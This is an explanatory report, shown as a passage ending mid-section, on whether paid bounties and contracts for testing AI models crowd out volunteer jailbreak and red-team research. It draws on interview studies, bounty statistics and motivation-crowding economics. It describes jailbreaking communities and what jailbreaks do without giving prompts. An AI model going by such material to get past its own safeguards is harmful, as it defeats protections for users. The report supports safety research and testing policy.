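# Would paying outside testers of AI models crowd out volunteer safety research?

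## Who looks for flaws in AI models, with and without pay

External testers look for flaws in AI models but do not work for the companies that developed them. Developers pay for some of this testing through bounties, contests and contracts. Hobbyists and academics do similar work without payment from the developer, and many of them began before most of the paid programmes existed. The spread of payment could reduce this unpaid work, an effect that economists and psychologists call crowding out. They have looked for it among groups as different as blood donors and open-source programmers.

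A developer that gained fifty paid testers but lost a hundred volunteers could end up paying for less testing than it used to get free. No study has yet measured whether anything like this happens with AI models, so the evidence has to come from related activities and from research on the testers themselves.

### Flaws, jailbreaks and testers

"Flaw" has a broad meaning in this field. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a stated or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The definition requires neither actual harm nor intent to cause it. A chatbot has a flaw if it gives one customer's data to another, or if it gives dangerous advice to a user in distress.

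Jailbreaks are the best-known kind of finding. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and many also add filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what those safeguards should have stopped. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while others are what Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* calls "universal", meaning that they consistently get past the safeguards across a wide range of topics.

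A person can look for jailbreaks without seeing the model's code, and often without knowing how to program, because the attack can consist of ordinary sentences typed into a chat window. Most other security research requires far more training. The pool of possible volunteers is therefore large, though few of them will ever write up what they find. Those who take the work seriously often call it red teaming, after the military exercise in which one group plays the enemy.

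A volunteer here means a hobbyist or academic who looks for flaws without pay from the developer. Academics do draw a salary, but it comes from a university and doesn't change when a developer introduces or withdraws a bounty.

### The unpaid side

Hobbyists mostly share their findings in public or semi-public places. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreaks in circulation, collected prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets. Its Reddit sources included a forum devoted to jailbreaks and the largest forum about ChatGPT, which then had 2.3 million accounts. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, ranked jailbreak prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), individuals uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and logged-in users voted them up or down based on whether they worked.

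Discord, a chat service made up of separate communities called servers, has since become an important meeting place. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 42.9 per cent of the jailbreaks in its collection appeared there first. That figure covers only what one project could collect, and private servers are hard to observe, so it is a poor guide to the size of the whole scene.

The best-documented hobbyist is known as Pliny the Prompter. Pliny posted a working jailbreak for GPT-4o on X within hours of OpenAI presenting the model on 13 May 2024. In an interview with VentureBeat (2024), Pliny cited a strong dislike of being told that something is forbidden, the pleasure of beating a well-funded opponent, and a wish to show the public that content filters achieve little. Pliny had founded a Discord community in May 2023, where members set each other challenges and taught newcomers.

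Academics publish papers instead. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, drew on a dataset of 359 papers on AI security and safety from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Many academics also tell the developer before they publish, with uneven results. Piao and colleagues describe a team that reported an attack on several commercial language systems and got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

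Some companies run unpaid disclosure programmes, which accept reports of flaws and offer thanks or public credit, usually with some protection from legal action, but no money. These programmes can be hard to find. When Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who look for AI flaws, many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to receive reports. Some developers also had two or three separate addresses for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues connect this confusion with the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media. Some people may therefore post a flaw publicly because they could not work out whom to tell, not because they wanted an audience.

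### The paid side

Payment takes four main forms:

- An open bounty promises money to anyone who submits a valid report. OpenAI (2026) launched one for safety problems on 25 March 2026, covering such things as attacks that hijack an AI agent acting on a user's behalf.
- An invitation-only bounty makes the same promise to testers whom the company has selected. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak on these terms, and asked everyone else to send safety concerns to an email address.
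- A prize contest sets a task and rewards the entrants who do best at it. An early example was HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in which entrants tried to force a model to print a set phrase against ten levels of increasing restrictions.
- A contract pays an individual or a firm for the work of testing, whether or not a flaw turns up.

Piao and colleagues read the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found that 40 per cent ran a bounty programme and about 16 per cent ran an unpaid disclosure programme. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address, and 36 per cent had no public reporting channel.

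The 40 per cent figure overstates how much money is on offer for flaws in AI models, because many of these bounties are for ordinary software bugs. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and only 33 bounty programmes both accepted such reports and published what they would pay for them. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks, only three of which put them in scope. OpenAI's open bounty also excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, to which researchers can apply. Open bounties therefore pay nothing for much of what hobbyists most like to do, so payment could affect that work only indirectly.

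Paid and unpaid testers overlap. Pliny told VentureBeat that contract work, including some red teaming, was a source of income at the time. The first detailed study of the community found that professionals also rely on what volunteers publish.

### What moved the early volunteers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after the release of ChatGPT. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews no longer added much to their categories. The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or nearly an hour per person.

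The group included professors, students, software engineers, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems with the owner's permission), an artist, an unemployed person and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft, Google or Scale AI. Almost all were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

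Inie and colleagues sorted participants' motives into intrinsic ones, where a person does something out of interest or enjoyment, and extrinsic ones, where the person does it for some further result. They report that most participants were primarily intrinsically motivated and did the work in their own time. They avoided exact counts but defined "most" as more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" as 7 to 13, and "some" as 4 to 6.

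Curiosity was one such motive. One participant described starting with an idle question about what a model would do, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Fun was another, and the researchers attribute it to most of the group. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one participant. Most people outside the professional red teams estimated that a single attack took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon.

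Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted the public to understand that developers did not have their models under control, whatever their chief executives believed. Another wanted software builders to know about a type of attack that had no fix, so they would not build products it could wreck. Inie and colleagues count this concern as intrinsic motivation, alongside curiosity and fun. That is defensible if intrinsic motivation includes conviction, but concern about harm could respond differently to money than fun does. Someone who fears a disaster has a reason to keep testing for as long as the danger lasts, while someone testing for fun can switch to another game.

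The extrinsic motives were reputation and professional interest. Many participants mentioned the credit that came from adding something useful to the discussion, or simply the attention. One had reached 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Participants were also careful about giving credit, and some refused it for ideas that weren't theirs. Some of the 28 already worked on a company's red team, some were researchers in the field, and others hoped to find work. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," said one participant, who also lost hours to idle questions. The same person can evidently be both curious and ambitious, so it is risky to divide volunteers into those who care about money and those who do not.

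The interviews also show how much the testers depended on one another for ideas, which they traded on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One tester estimated that the active core was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter. A member of a professional red team said that when language models arrived, the team started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. If volunteers stopped publishing, paid testers would lose some of the ideas they work from.

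The 28 interviews show that these motives existed and that people combined them, but not how common each one was among testers in general, which Inie and colleagues did not set out to measure. Because they began with the people who were most visible online, they were likely to miss anyone who reported flaws privately or worked under a secrecy agreement. They also found participants through referrals, which tend to bring in people who know each other and may think alike. One early interviewee joined the researchers to help analyse the material, bringing inside knowledge and perhaps some of the community's own view of itself. People explaining their hobby to a researcher on video are also probably more willing to mention curiosity than vanity as a motive.

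The timing of Inie and colleagues' interviews matters most. The interviews were already more than two years old when Dolan (2025) presented the work as a new study in the journal *PLOS One*, and formal red teams for language models had barely existed when they took place. Piao and colleagues, who traced the history of AI companies' reporting policies, found AI-related changes at only three companies in 2021 and 2022 together, seven in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Inie and colleagues therefore interviewed the volunteers before most of the money arrived. Their study is a useful baseline for measuring later change, but no later survey seems to have gone back to the same community.

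In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). This survey is the nearest thing to an update, though it covers a different population. About a quarter, 231 people, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. Of these, 129 were exploring the system's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a specific piece of information, with some people giving more than one reason.

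Ordinary users thus also report curiosity and fun as motives, well after the first excitement about ChatGPT. But the questionnaire listed only those three motives, with room to write in others, so it is a poor guide to how many people act out of concern about harm or for reputation. Someone who rewords a refused question to get the answer is also not testing anything on the public's behalf. Grosse and Ebert suggest that, for most of these people, "exploring a new technology" may be a better name for the activity than jailbreaking. Bounties will have little effect on this casual experimenting, because few of the people who do it would think of filing a report.

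The volunteers who could be crowded out are the much smaller number who test persistently, write up what they find and let others use it. In the winter of 2022–23 they did this mostly because they enjoyed it, were worried, or hoped to be noticed. Some may since have got the job they wanted, and others can see that work they used to do for free is now paid. If developers pay for some of this work, will volunteers do less of the rest?

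## What it would mean for payment to crowd out volunteers

Volunteers could contribute less for different reasons. The *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) cites six studies under the heading "loss of volunteer developers". A volunteer who disappears from a project's records may have lost interest in the work, taken a paid job doing the same thing, or left because someone else is now paid to do it. In AI testing, a person may also work as hard as before but no longer be able to publish the results. "Crowding out" can refer to any of these, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

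### Four effects under one name

Motivation crowding out occurs when rewarding people for a task weakens their own wish to do it. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, stress that this is a change in people's preferences. They contrast it with other effects that economists call crowding out but that leave preferences unchanged, such as the fall in private donations when a government subsidises the same cause. Psychologists and economists still dispute how often rewards weaken motives, partly because, as *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* explains, the two fields developed separate literatures.

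Isolating this effect requires finding people who do less when offered a reward that gives them no other reason to do less. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) comes close. It compared donations with and without a private incentive that covered gifts only up to a certain size. People who already gave more than that had no reason to cut back, yet they gave 13 per cent less when the incentive was on offer, and the most generous cut back furthest. They weren't leaving for paid work or bound to secrecy. But they may have taken the limit as a sign of how much was enough, rather than come to enjoy giving less. Giving money also takes little time or skill, so the 13 per cent figure doesn't predict how much less testers would do. Among testers, the equivalent would be a hobbyist who wins a bounty one month and finds the next month that unpaid jailbreaking feels like work.

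Displacement shifts people or hours to paid work without changing people's motives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a summary of research on rewards for giving and volunteering, describes Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio, only some of which offered rewards at any one time. Part of the increase in turnout at the rewarded drives came from donors switching from neighbouring drives that offered no reward. These donors were still willing to give blood, but went where they would get something for it. Similarly, an academic might spend a free month on a paid contest instead of an unpaid audit. Displacement may even be welcome if the paid work deals with a more serious danger than the audit would have.

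Withdrawal happens when unpaid people do less because others are paid. In 2006 a group of leading developers from Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, arranged to pay two of the project's release managers. Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues (2006), in *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"*, objected that this created a two-class project, and reported that other contributors had cut their work or left. Nobody had offered those contributors money, so being paid could not have made them less interested in the work, and they had no paid post to move to. The cause is in dispute. Byfield, in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*, reports that one of the two paid managers agreed that some people had drastically cut their involvement, while another developer denied that anyone had undermined the release.

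Volunteers can withdraw without feeling resentment. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* sets out a standard economic model in which donors care only about the total amount of help that reaches people, so they give one dollar less for every dollar the government adds. Donors who enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a "warm glow", have less reason to cut back. Outside the laboratory, most studies find that public spending reduces private giving only slightly or not at all, and a few find that it increases giving. If this model applies to testers, those who are worried about harm have a reason to stop once a paid team seems to have the danger under control, while those who test for fun do not.

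Secrecy can harm the public even if volunteers do as much testing as before. Suppose a hobbyist who would have posted a jailbreak on Reddit instead submits it to a bounty that requires secrecy. They do the same work and enjoy it as much, but only the developer learns of the flaw. If the bounty allowed publication, the public would lose nothing. In the 2025 conference talk *Everything Old Is New Again*, the lawyer Kendra Albert describes bounty platforms for ordinary software whose confidentiality terms can bar researchers from ever sharing what they report. In *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, Schneier (2020) quotes a bug finder who felt that companies were "trying to buy researcher silence".

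### The argument and what each part of it supports

The full case against payment has four premises:

- P1: Volunteers act mainly from intrinsic or social motives.
- P2: Paying some people weakens those motives or draws people away from unpaid work.
- P3: The effort lost exceeds the effort that pay brings in.
- P4: Paid work does not replace what is lost in kind, namely research that is public, wide-ranging and independent.

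People who worry about crowding out may mean any of three things. They may mean that payment reduces unpaid testing, which follows from P2 alone. They may mean that it reduces testing overall, which requires P3 as well. Or they may mean that it leaves the public with less of the research it used to get, which requires P2 and P4 and could be true even if total effort went up. None of these conclusions implies that developers should stop paying, because the extra paid work might prevent more harm than the lost public work would have.

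P1 matters only to the part of P2 that concerns motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, model a person who has some non-financial reason to contribute to a common good and then receives a subsidy for it. Without that reason, the subsidy has nothing to crowd out, and several experiments have found larger effects on people who started out more committed. Displacement can happen without such commitment. The volunteers in the study by Inie and colleagues who hoped to be hired, for example, would be easy to draw away and perhaps hard to demotivate. So even if P1 is false, volunteers could still leave unpaid work in large numbers.

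The interviews support P1 for people who test persistently, but stated motives may be a poor guide to the hours people put in. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) pooled 41 studies of open-source programmers and similar contributors. Intrinsic motives, such as enjoyment, altruism and attachment to the community, had a correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to keep contributing but only 0.21 with the effort they made. For extrinsic motives, the correlations were 0.32 with intention and 0.28 with effort. The difference between the two correlations with effort could be due to chance. The extrinsic motives also include reputation, which is a social motive, so the result weakens P1 less than it first appears to.

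Omidmand and Nosratabadi also looked for signs that money undermines enjoyment, and found none. People who were paid, or who cared about money, tended to enjoy the work slightly more. This is weak evidence against P2 because, as they point out, pay may "sort rather than crowd". If companies hire the volunteers who like the work best, paid contributors will report more enjoyment than unpaid ones, even if every one of them enjoyed it more before being hired. Displacement can therefore hide a loss of motivation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first payment to after it.

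*The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers* (Tassi and Voorintholt, 2026) comes closer to that design. Many German clubs and charities pay their volunteers a small allowance, and in 2013 the government raised the tax-free limit on it from €2,100 to €2,400 a year. Tassi and Voorintholt used tax records to compare volunteers who had been at the old limit with others who had received less. They found no evidence that the higher limit changed how many years people stayed in a position.

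However, all of these volunteers were already receiving money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish the effect of being paid at all from the effect of being paid more, and raising an existing allowance can show only the second. A developer that opens its first bounty for a kind of flaw is starting to pay for reports that people used to make for free.

P3 is the most demanding premise. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call it crowding out when a reward achieves less than it would have if people's other motives had stayed the same, and "strong" crowding out only when the reward reduces the total. They reanalyse an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students could contribute to a common pot, in some rounds with a bonus for whoever gave most. Average contributions were 37 units with no bonus and 53 with a large one. Each extra unit of bonus added about 0.31 units of contribution,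 compared with the 0.42 they would expect if other motives had been unaffected. Weaker motives therefore reduced the bonus's effect by about a quarter, but contributions still rose, so P2 was true in this experiment and P3 was false.

Paying volunteers can also make them work less. *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?*, by Frey and Goette, found this effect among Swiss volunteers. According to Frey and Jegen's account of the study, larger payments increased the amount of work, but being paid at all reduced it, and at the median payment the reduction outweighed the increase.

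Both results concern the effort of the people who were offered the money. For AI testing, P3 must also cover newcomers attracted by the money, unpaid people who withdraw, and testers who come from elsewhere. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that after Google raised its bounties for software bugs in 2024, experienced researchers turned to the better-paid bugs and a few very productive newcomers joined. Wang and colleagues suspect that the higher bounties drew the newcomers away from other work, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss elsewhere. A developer that counts only its own reports will miss such losses.

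P4 concerns what sort of work gets done. Longpre and colleagues list four advantages of independent evaluation over work that a company does itself or contracts out: more people can take part, they cover more ground between them, they have no conflict of interest, and they can react quickly when a problem appears. A contract gives up some of these advantages because the developer chooses the testers and usually the subject. An open bounty keeps participation wide but limits the subject to what its rules accept, and current rules often exclude jailbreaks. A developer could widen the rules and let testers publish, so P4 depends at least as much on the terms of the payment as on the payment itself.

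*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which P4 causes harm even without P3. The model compares two ways of handling flaws in ordinary software. In one, a public body accepts reports from unpaid finders and warns everybody. In the other, a company buys the reports and warns only its subscribers. Payment makes finders work harder and discourages criminal hackers, who become less likely to find a flaw first. But society almost always does worse with the company, because the company can gain customers by leaking flaws, which endangers everyone who hasn't subscribed. Even if the company never leaks, society does worse than with the public body when volunteers would have found enough of the flaws anyway. The best result comes from a publicly funded body that pays finders and then warns everybody, which keeps the benefit of payment without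 the secrecy.

The economic model applies only partly to AI. A developer that learns of a jailbreak privately can try to fix its AI model for all its users, which would leave them better off than the non-subscribers in the economic model. But other developers whose AI models share the weakness, and outside researchers who might have built on the finding, are in the same position as the non-subscribers.

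### An invented example

These made-up figures show how total effort and public effort can move in opposite directions. A thousand volunteers spend 4,000 hours a month testing one developer's models and publish what they find. Sixty heavy contributors account for 1,200 of those hours, or 20 each. The other 940 contribute 2,800 hours, about three each. The developer then hires the 60 for a total of 1,800 hours a month under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to publish. They stop all their unpaid work, and the other 940 cut their hours by some share, *c*.

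Total effort is now 1,800 + 2,800 × (1 − *c*) hours. It falls below the original 4,000 only if *c* exceeds 600/2,800, or about 21 per cent. Public effort is now 2,800 × (1 − *c*) hours, which is 30 per cent below the original 4,000 even if none of the 940 cuts back.

| Cut by the other 940 (*c*) | Total hours | Change | Public hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,600 | +15% | 2,800 | −30% |
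| 10% | 4,320 | +8% | 2,520 | −37% |
| 21.4% | 4,000 | 0% | 2,200 | −45% |
| 40% | 3,480 | −13% | 1,680 | −58% |

Hiring the 60 testers displaces 1,200 unpaid hours, their NDAs keep 1,800 hours of paid work secret, and *c* measures how much the remaining 940 volunteers cut back. Those volunteers might do less out of resentment, or because they think the professionals have the problem covered. They might also run short of ideas, since the 60 used to post the tricks that everyone else tried out.

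Motivation crowding out among the 60 would not show in these figures until the contracts ended. If they each then went back to 20 unpaid hours a month, the money had only displaced their volunteer hours while the contracts lasted. If they each volunteered only 12 hours a month, and nothing else in their lives had changed, the money had reduced their motivation, and the community would have 480 fewer volunteer hours a month than before the contracts.

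The public loss depends heavily on how much of the paid work the contracts allow to be published. If the developer let the 60 publish everything, and the others did not cut back, public effort would rise by 15 per cent, as would the total. Two-thirds of the paid work would have to be publishable for public effort to stay at its original level.

It also matters whom the developer hires. If it had given the 1,800 hours to outsiders, total effort would have fallen only if the volunteers cut their 4,000 hours by more than 45 per cent. Yet *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024), a study of the programming language Rust, recommends that companies hire existing contributors, because they may be better at balancing the company's aims with the community's. It also notes reports that several of Rust's core developers left over Amazon's involvement. Hiring existing volunteers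 might therefore keep *c* low, but the project would lose 1,200 unpaid hours from the first day.

Hours are also a crude measure. Suppose the 60 find flaws twice as fast as everyone else. The others would then have to cut their hours by more than 43 per cent, instead of 21, for the total number of flaws found to fall. But the number found in public would fall by 46 per cent as soon as the 60 signed their contracts.

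## Why a payment can weaken the wish to do a task

One half of P2, the claim that payment weakens a person's own wish to do something, began with a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci. College students played with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the first, they played as they liked. In the second, Deci paid one group for solving the puzzle and the other nothing. In the third, both groups played freely again, and Deci measured how long they kept at it. As Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) recount in *Pay Enough*, the students who had earned money spent less time on the puzzle than the others, and Deci concluded that the reward had reduced their interest.

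Other psychologists found similar effects with word tasks and drawing. They deliberately studied people who had some interest to lose. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, an early study of nursery children included only the half who had shown the most spontaneous interest in a new drawing activity.

These experiments measure what people do after the reward has ended. They are more relevant to whether a hobbyist tests models unpaid after winning a bounty than to how hard the hobbyist works while the bounty is open.

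Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people infer their own motives partly from what they do. Students who solve puzzles without pay conclude that they enjoy them, because they see no other reason for doing it. If they are paid, the money is another possible reason, so they give less weight to their enjoyment and have less reason to continue once the payments stop. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

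The other explanation is that people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled by somebody else. Frey and Jegen add that a reward can hurt people's self-esteem if they take it to mean that nobody has recognised their commitment. If they find the reward supportive, they should feel freer and more competent, and their interest should grow. Frey and Jegen give the example of a patient who often failed to take her blood pressure medicine, despite her doctor's warnings and a couple of visits to the emergency room. She changed her behaviour when a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best.

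Payment still encourages effort, so the net result depends on two opposing effects. Frey and Jegen describe a person who works until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. A payment raises effort because slacking now means earning less (the price effect), but it may also lower effort by making each extra hour less satisfying (the crowding effect). Effort falls only if the crowding effect is larger.

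### The dispute over the experiments

By the 1990s psychologists had run enough of these experiments to pool the results, but they disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce concluded that the harm rewards did to people's wish to do a task was limited and easy to prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan, in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), pooled 128 studies and found harm from most kinds of reward. The table gives the 1999 results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people in a group differ. The last column, added for this report, gives the nearest equivalent in AI testing.

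| What earns the reward | Effect on later unpaid activity | Effect on stated interest | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 | Contract paid by the hour |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 | Flat bounty for each valid flaw |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant fall | Bounty that rises with severity, or a contest prize |

An effect of −0.40 is moderate. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person in the rewarded group later does less of the task than about 66 per cent of the unrewarded group, compared with 50 per cent if the reward made no difference. For −0.28 the figure is about 61 per cent. Praise, by contrast, increased people's interest.

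Frey and Jegen side with Deci and colleagues. They report that Cameron and Pierce, in their 1994 analysis, left out nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers, used some mistaken control groups, and included boring tasks. The boring tasks matter most, because people cannot lose an interest they never had, so averaging these tasks with enjoyable ones hides any loss. Cameron and Pierce insisted in 1996 that they had included all the relevant studies. Deci, Koestner and Ryan still called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001).

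Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, separated boring tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased people's later interest in the boring tasks. They reduced later interest in the interesting tasks if they were tangible, expected, and only loosely tied to how well people did. When rewards for interesting tasks were closely tied to performance, interest rose or stayed the same.

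The two camps therefore agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Both found that people lose interest in an enjoyable task if someone promises them money merely for taking part. They still disagree about rewards for doing well, the kind a bounty usually resembles. Deci and colleagues found that these rewards reduced interest by 0.28 standard deviations, while Cameron and colleagues found no reduction.

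Both results may apply only partly to persistent testers. Nearly all of these studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, and many of the participants were children. Someone who has spent a year of evenings breaking chatbots already knows why they do it, so a single payment is less likely to change how they see their motives. The experimenters also rarely repeated the reward, and behaviourist critics objected in the 1970s that such studies couldn't show long-run effects.

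Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that the early experimenters did not check whether students who earned money from one puzzle would lose interest in a different one. OpenAI's open bounty pays for attacks that hijack AI agents but excludes jailbreaks. It could reduce paid testers' interest in jailbreaking if people lose interest in tasks similar to the rewarded one, but not if they lose interest only in the rewarded task itself.

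### Payment as bad news about the task

An offer of payment may also make people wonder why anyone needs to pay them. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) model a payer who knows how unpleasant a task is and a worker who has only a rough idea. The payer has most reason to offer a bonus when the task is unpleasant, because the worker may already suspect that it is and be inclined to refuse. The worker understands this and takes a generous offer as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

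In the model, the worker succeeds with probability *θ* and gets a personal benefit *V* from success, plus a bonus *b*. The worker doesn't know the cost of the effort but forms an estimate, *ĉ*, after seeing the bonus. The worker accepts the task if

*θ* × (*V* + *b*) ≥ *ĉ*

A higher bonus raises the left-hand side directly. It also raises *ĉ*, because it makes the worker suspect that the task is worse than it looked.

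Suppose a worker is certain to succeed at a task, values success at 10, and expects the effort to be a burden of 9. The worker would do the task unpaid. If offered a bonus of 3, the worker infers that the burden is really 12. The worker still accepts, because success and the bonus are together worth 13, but stops when the bonus ends, because success alone is worth only 10. Bénabou and Tirole prove more generally that, among the bonuses a rational payer would offer, a larger one gets more effort while it lasts but leaves the worker with a lower opinion of the task. The loss of motivation appears after the bonus ends, as it did in Deci's third session, and can spread to similar tasks. For example, a child whose parents pay for maths homework may conclude that physics homework is unpleasant too.

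Charging people to do a task can also make them want to do it more. Bénabou and Tirole cite Tom Sawyer, who got other boys to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence.

A bonus discourages people in this way only if the payer knows something about the task, or about the worker's ability, that the worker does not, and is more inclined to offer money when that information is bad. If payers are more inclined to offer money when the information is good, the offer encourages people instead. Bénabou and Tirole expect this gap in knowledge to be wider in new occupations than in standardised jobs.

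Experienced hobbyists know far better than any developer how much they enjoy finding flaws in AI models, so a bounty gives them little reason to reconsider. Newcomers are easier to put off. But a developer knows more than outsiders about how hard its model is to break, so people may take a large bounty as a sign of a difficult target. That would deter some people and attract others, presumably including Pliny, who enjoys beating well-funded opponents.

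Bénabou and Tirole also point out that high rewards and low effort can occur together even when every reward increases effort, because payers offer the most where people would otherwise be least willing to work. If a study of bounties found that the best-paid kinds of flaw attracted the fewest reports, that would not show that the money had driven testers away, since those flaws might be the hardest to find.

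### Payment and reputation

Volunteers who publish what they find also earn a reputation, and payment can spoil it even if they enjoy the work as much as ever. Take a tester who gets enjoyment worth 10 from an evening's work and a reputation for public spirit worth 6. The evening costs the tester 14 in time and effort. These figures are invented, but they show how a small payment can do worse than none:

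| Payment | Enjoyment | Reputation | Total benefit | Cost | Does the tester work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 14 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 14 | Yes |

The payment of 3 leads everyone to assume that the tester did the work for the money, so the tester loses the reputation worth 6, gains 3 and stops testing. Any payment below 4 would have the same result if it did the same damage to the tester's reputation. A tester who got enjoyment worth 15 would continue at every level of pay. The original tester would also continue if the payment of 3 destroyed only half of the reputation.

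Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), work out how much reputation a payment should destroy. Each person chooses how much to contribute so as to get the largest value of the following sum, given here with simpler letters than theirs:

(*v* + *m* × *y*) × *a* − *C*(*a*) + *R* × E(*v* | *a*, *y*) − *G* × E(*m* | *a*, *y*)

The symbols mean:

- *a*: the amount the person contributes, such as hours of testing.
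- *y*: the payment for each unit contributed.
- *v*: how much the person values contributing for its own sake.
- *m*: how much the person values money.
- *C*(*a*): the cost of contributing *a*, in time and effort.
- E(*v* | *a*, *y*): what other people estimate *v* to be, once they have seen the contribution and the payment on offer.
- E(*m* | *a*, *y*): their estimate of *m*, formed in the same way.
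- *R*: how much the person cares about looking public-spirited, multiplied by how visible the contribution is.
- *G*: how much the person cares about not looking greedy, multiplied by the same visibility.

If nobody will ever know about the contribution, *R* and *G* are both zero, and only the ordinary effect of pay remains.

Other people see only what someone contributed and what payment was offered. When no payment is offered, a large contribution is good evidence of a high *v*. A payment weakens that evidence, because a high *m* could also explain the contribution. As the payment rises, observers attribute more of the contribution to money.

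To get an exact answer, Bénabou and Tirole assume that *v* and *m* follow bell curves and that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If *v* and *m* are unrelated and nobody worries about looking greedy, the average contribution is

(average *v* + average *m* × *y*) / *k* + *R* / (1 + *s*² × *y*²)

Here *k* measures how fast the cost of effort rises, and *s* is the spread of *m* divided by the spread of *v*. The first part rises steadily with pay. The second part, the effort that people make for the sake of reputation, shrinks as pay rises. In one of the cases they plot, average *v* is 4, average *m* is 3, *k* is 1, *s* is 0.2 and *R* is 44. The formula then gives these contributions:

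| Payment (*y*) | Effort from interest and pay | Effort from reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 43 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

A payment of 1 raises contributions slightly, but a payment of 7 would bring in about a sixth less than no payment at all. Contributions do not recover fully until the payment reaches about 13. People in this example care a great deal about reputation. If *R* were below about 23 and the other figures stayed the same, higher pay would never reduce contributions.

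Even the smallest payments can reduce contributions if people also mind looking greedy. Raising the payment slightly above zero then changes the average contribution at a rate of (average *m*)/*k* − *G* × *s*². If people differ much more in their desire for money than in their interest in the task, *s* is large, and even a slight fear of looking greedy makes contributions drop sharply as soon as any money is offered. The payment also changes who takes part, as some people who care more about money join and some of the more public-spirited leave.

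Nobody's preferences change in this model, so the result falls outside Frey and Jegen's definition of motivation crowding out. Bénabou and Tirole offer a second interpretation that comes closer to that definition. In it, people remember what they did but forget exactly why, and they judge their own character partly by their record. Payment can then make their good deeds a less clear sign of their character to themselves, even if nobody else is watching.

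Ariely, Bracha and Meier, in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested the part of the theory that concerns other people's opinions. They compared public and private good deeds, since a deed can only impress people who see it. They found that people did good deeds partly to win approval and that money weakened this motive, so payment was more likely to backfire when the deeds were public.

### Pay enough or don't pay at all

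In two experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini ran in Israel, people did worse with a small payment than with none. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other groups also got a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. The group with no extra payment averaged 28.4 correct answers. The group on a tenth of a shekel averaged 23.1, and the two better-paid groups averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

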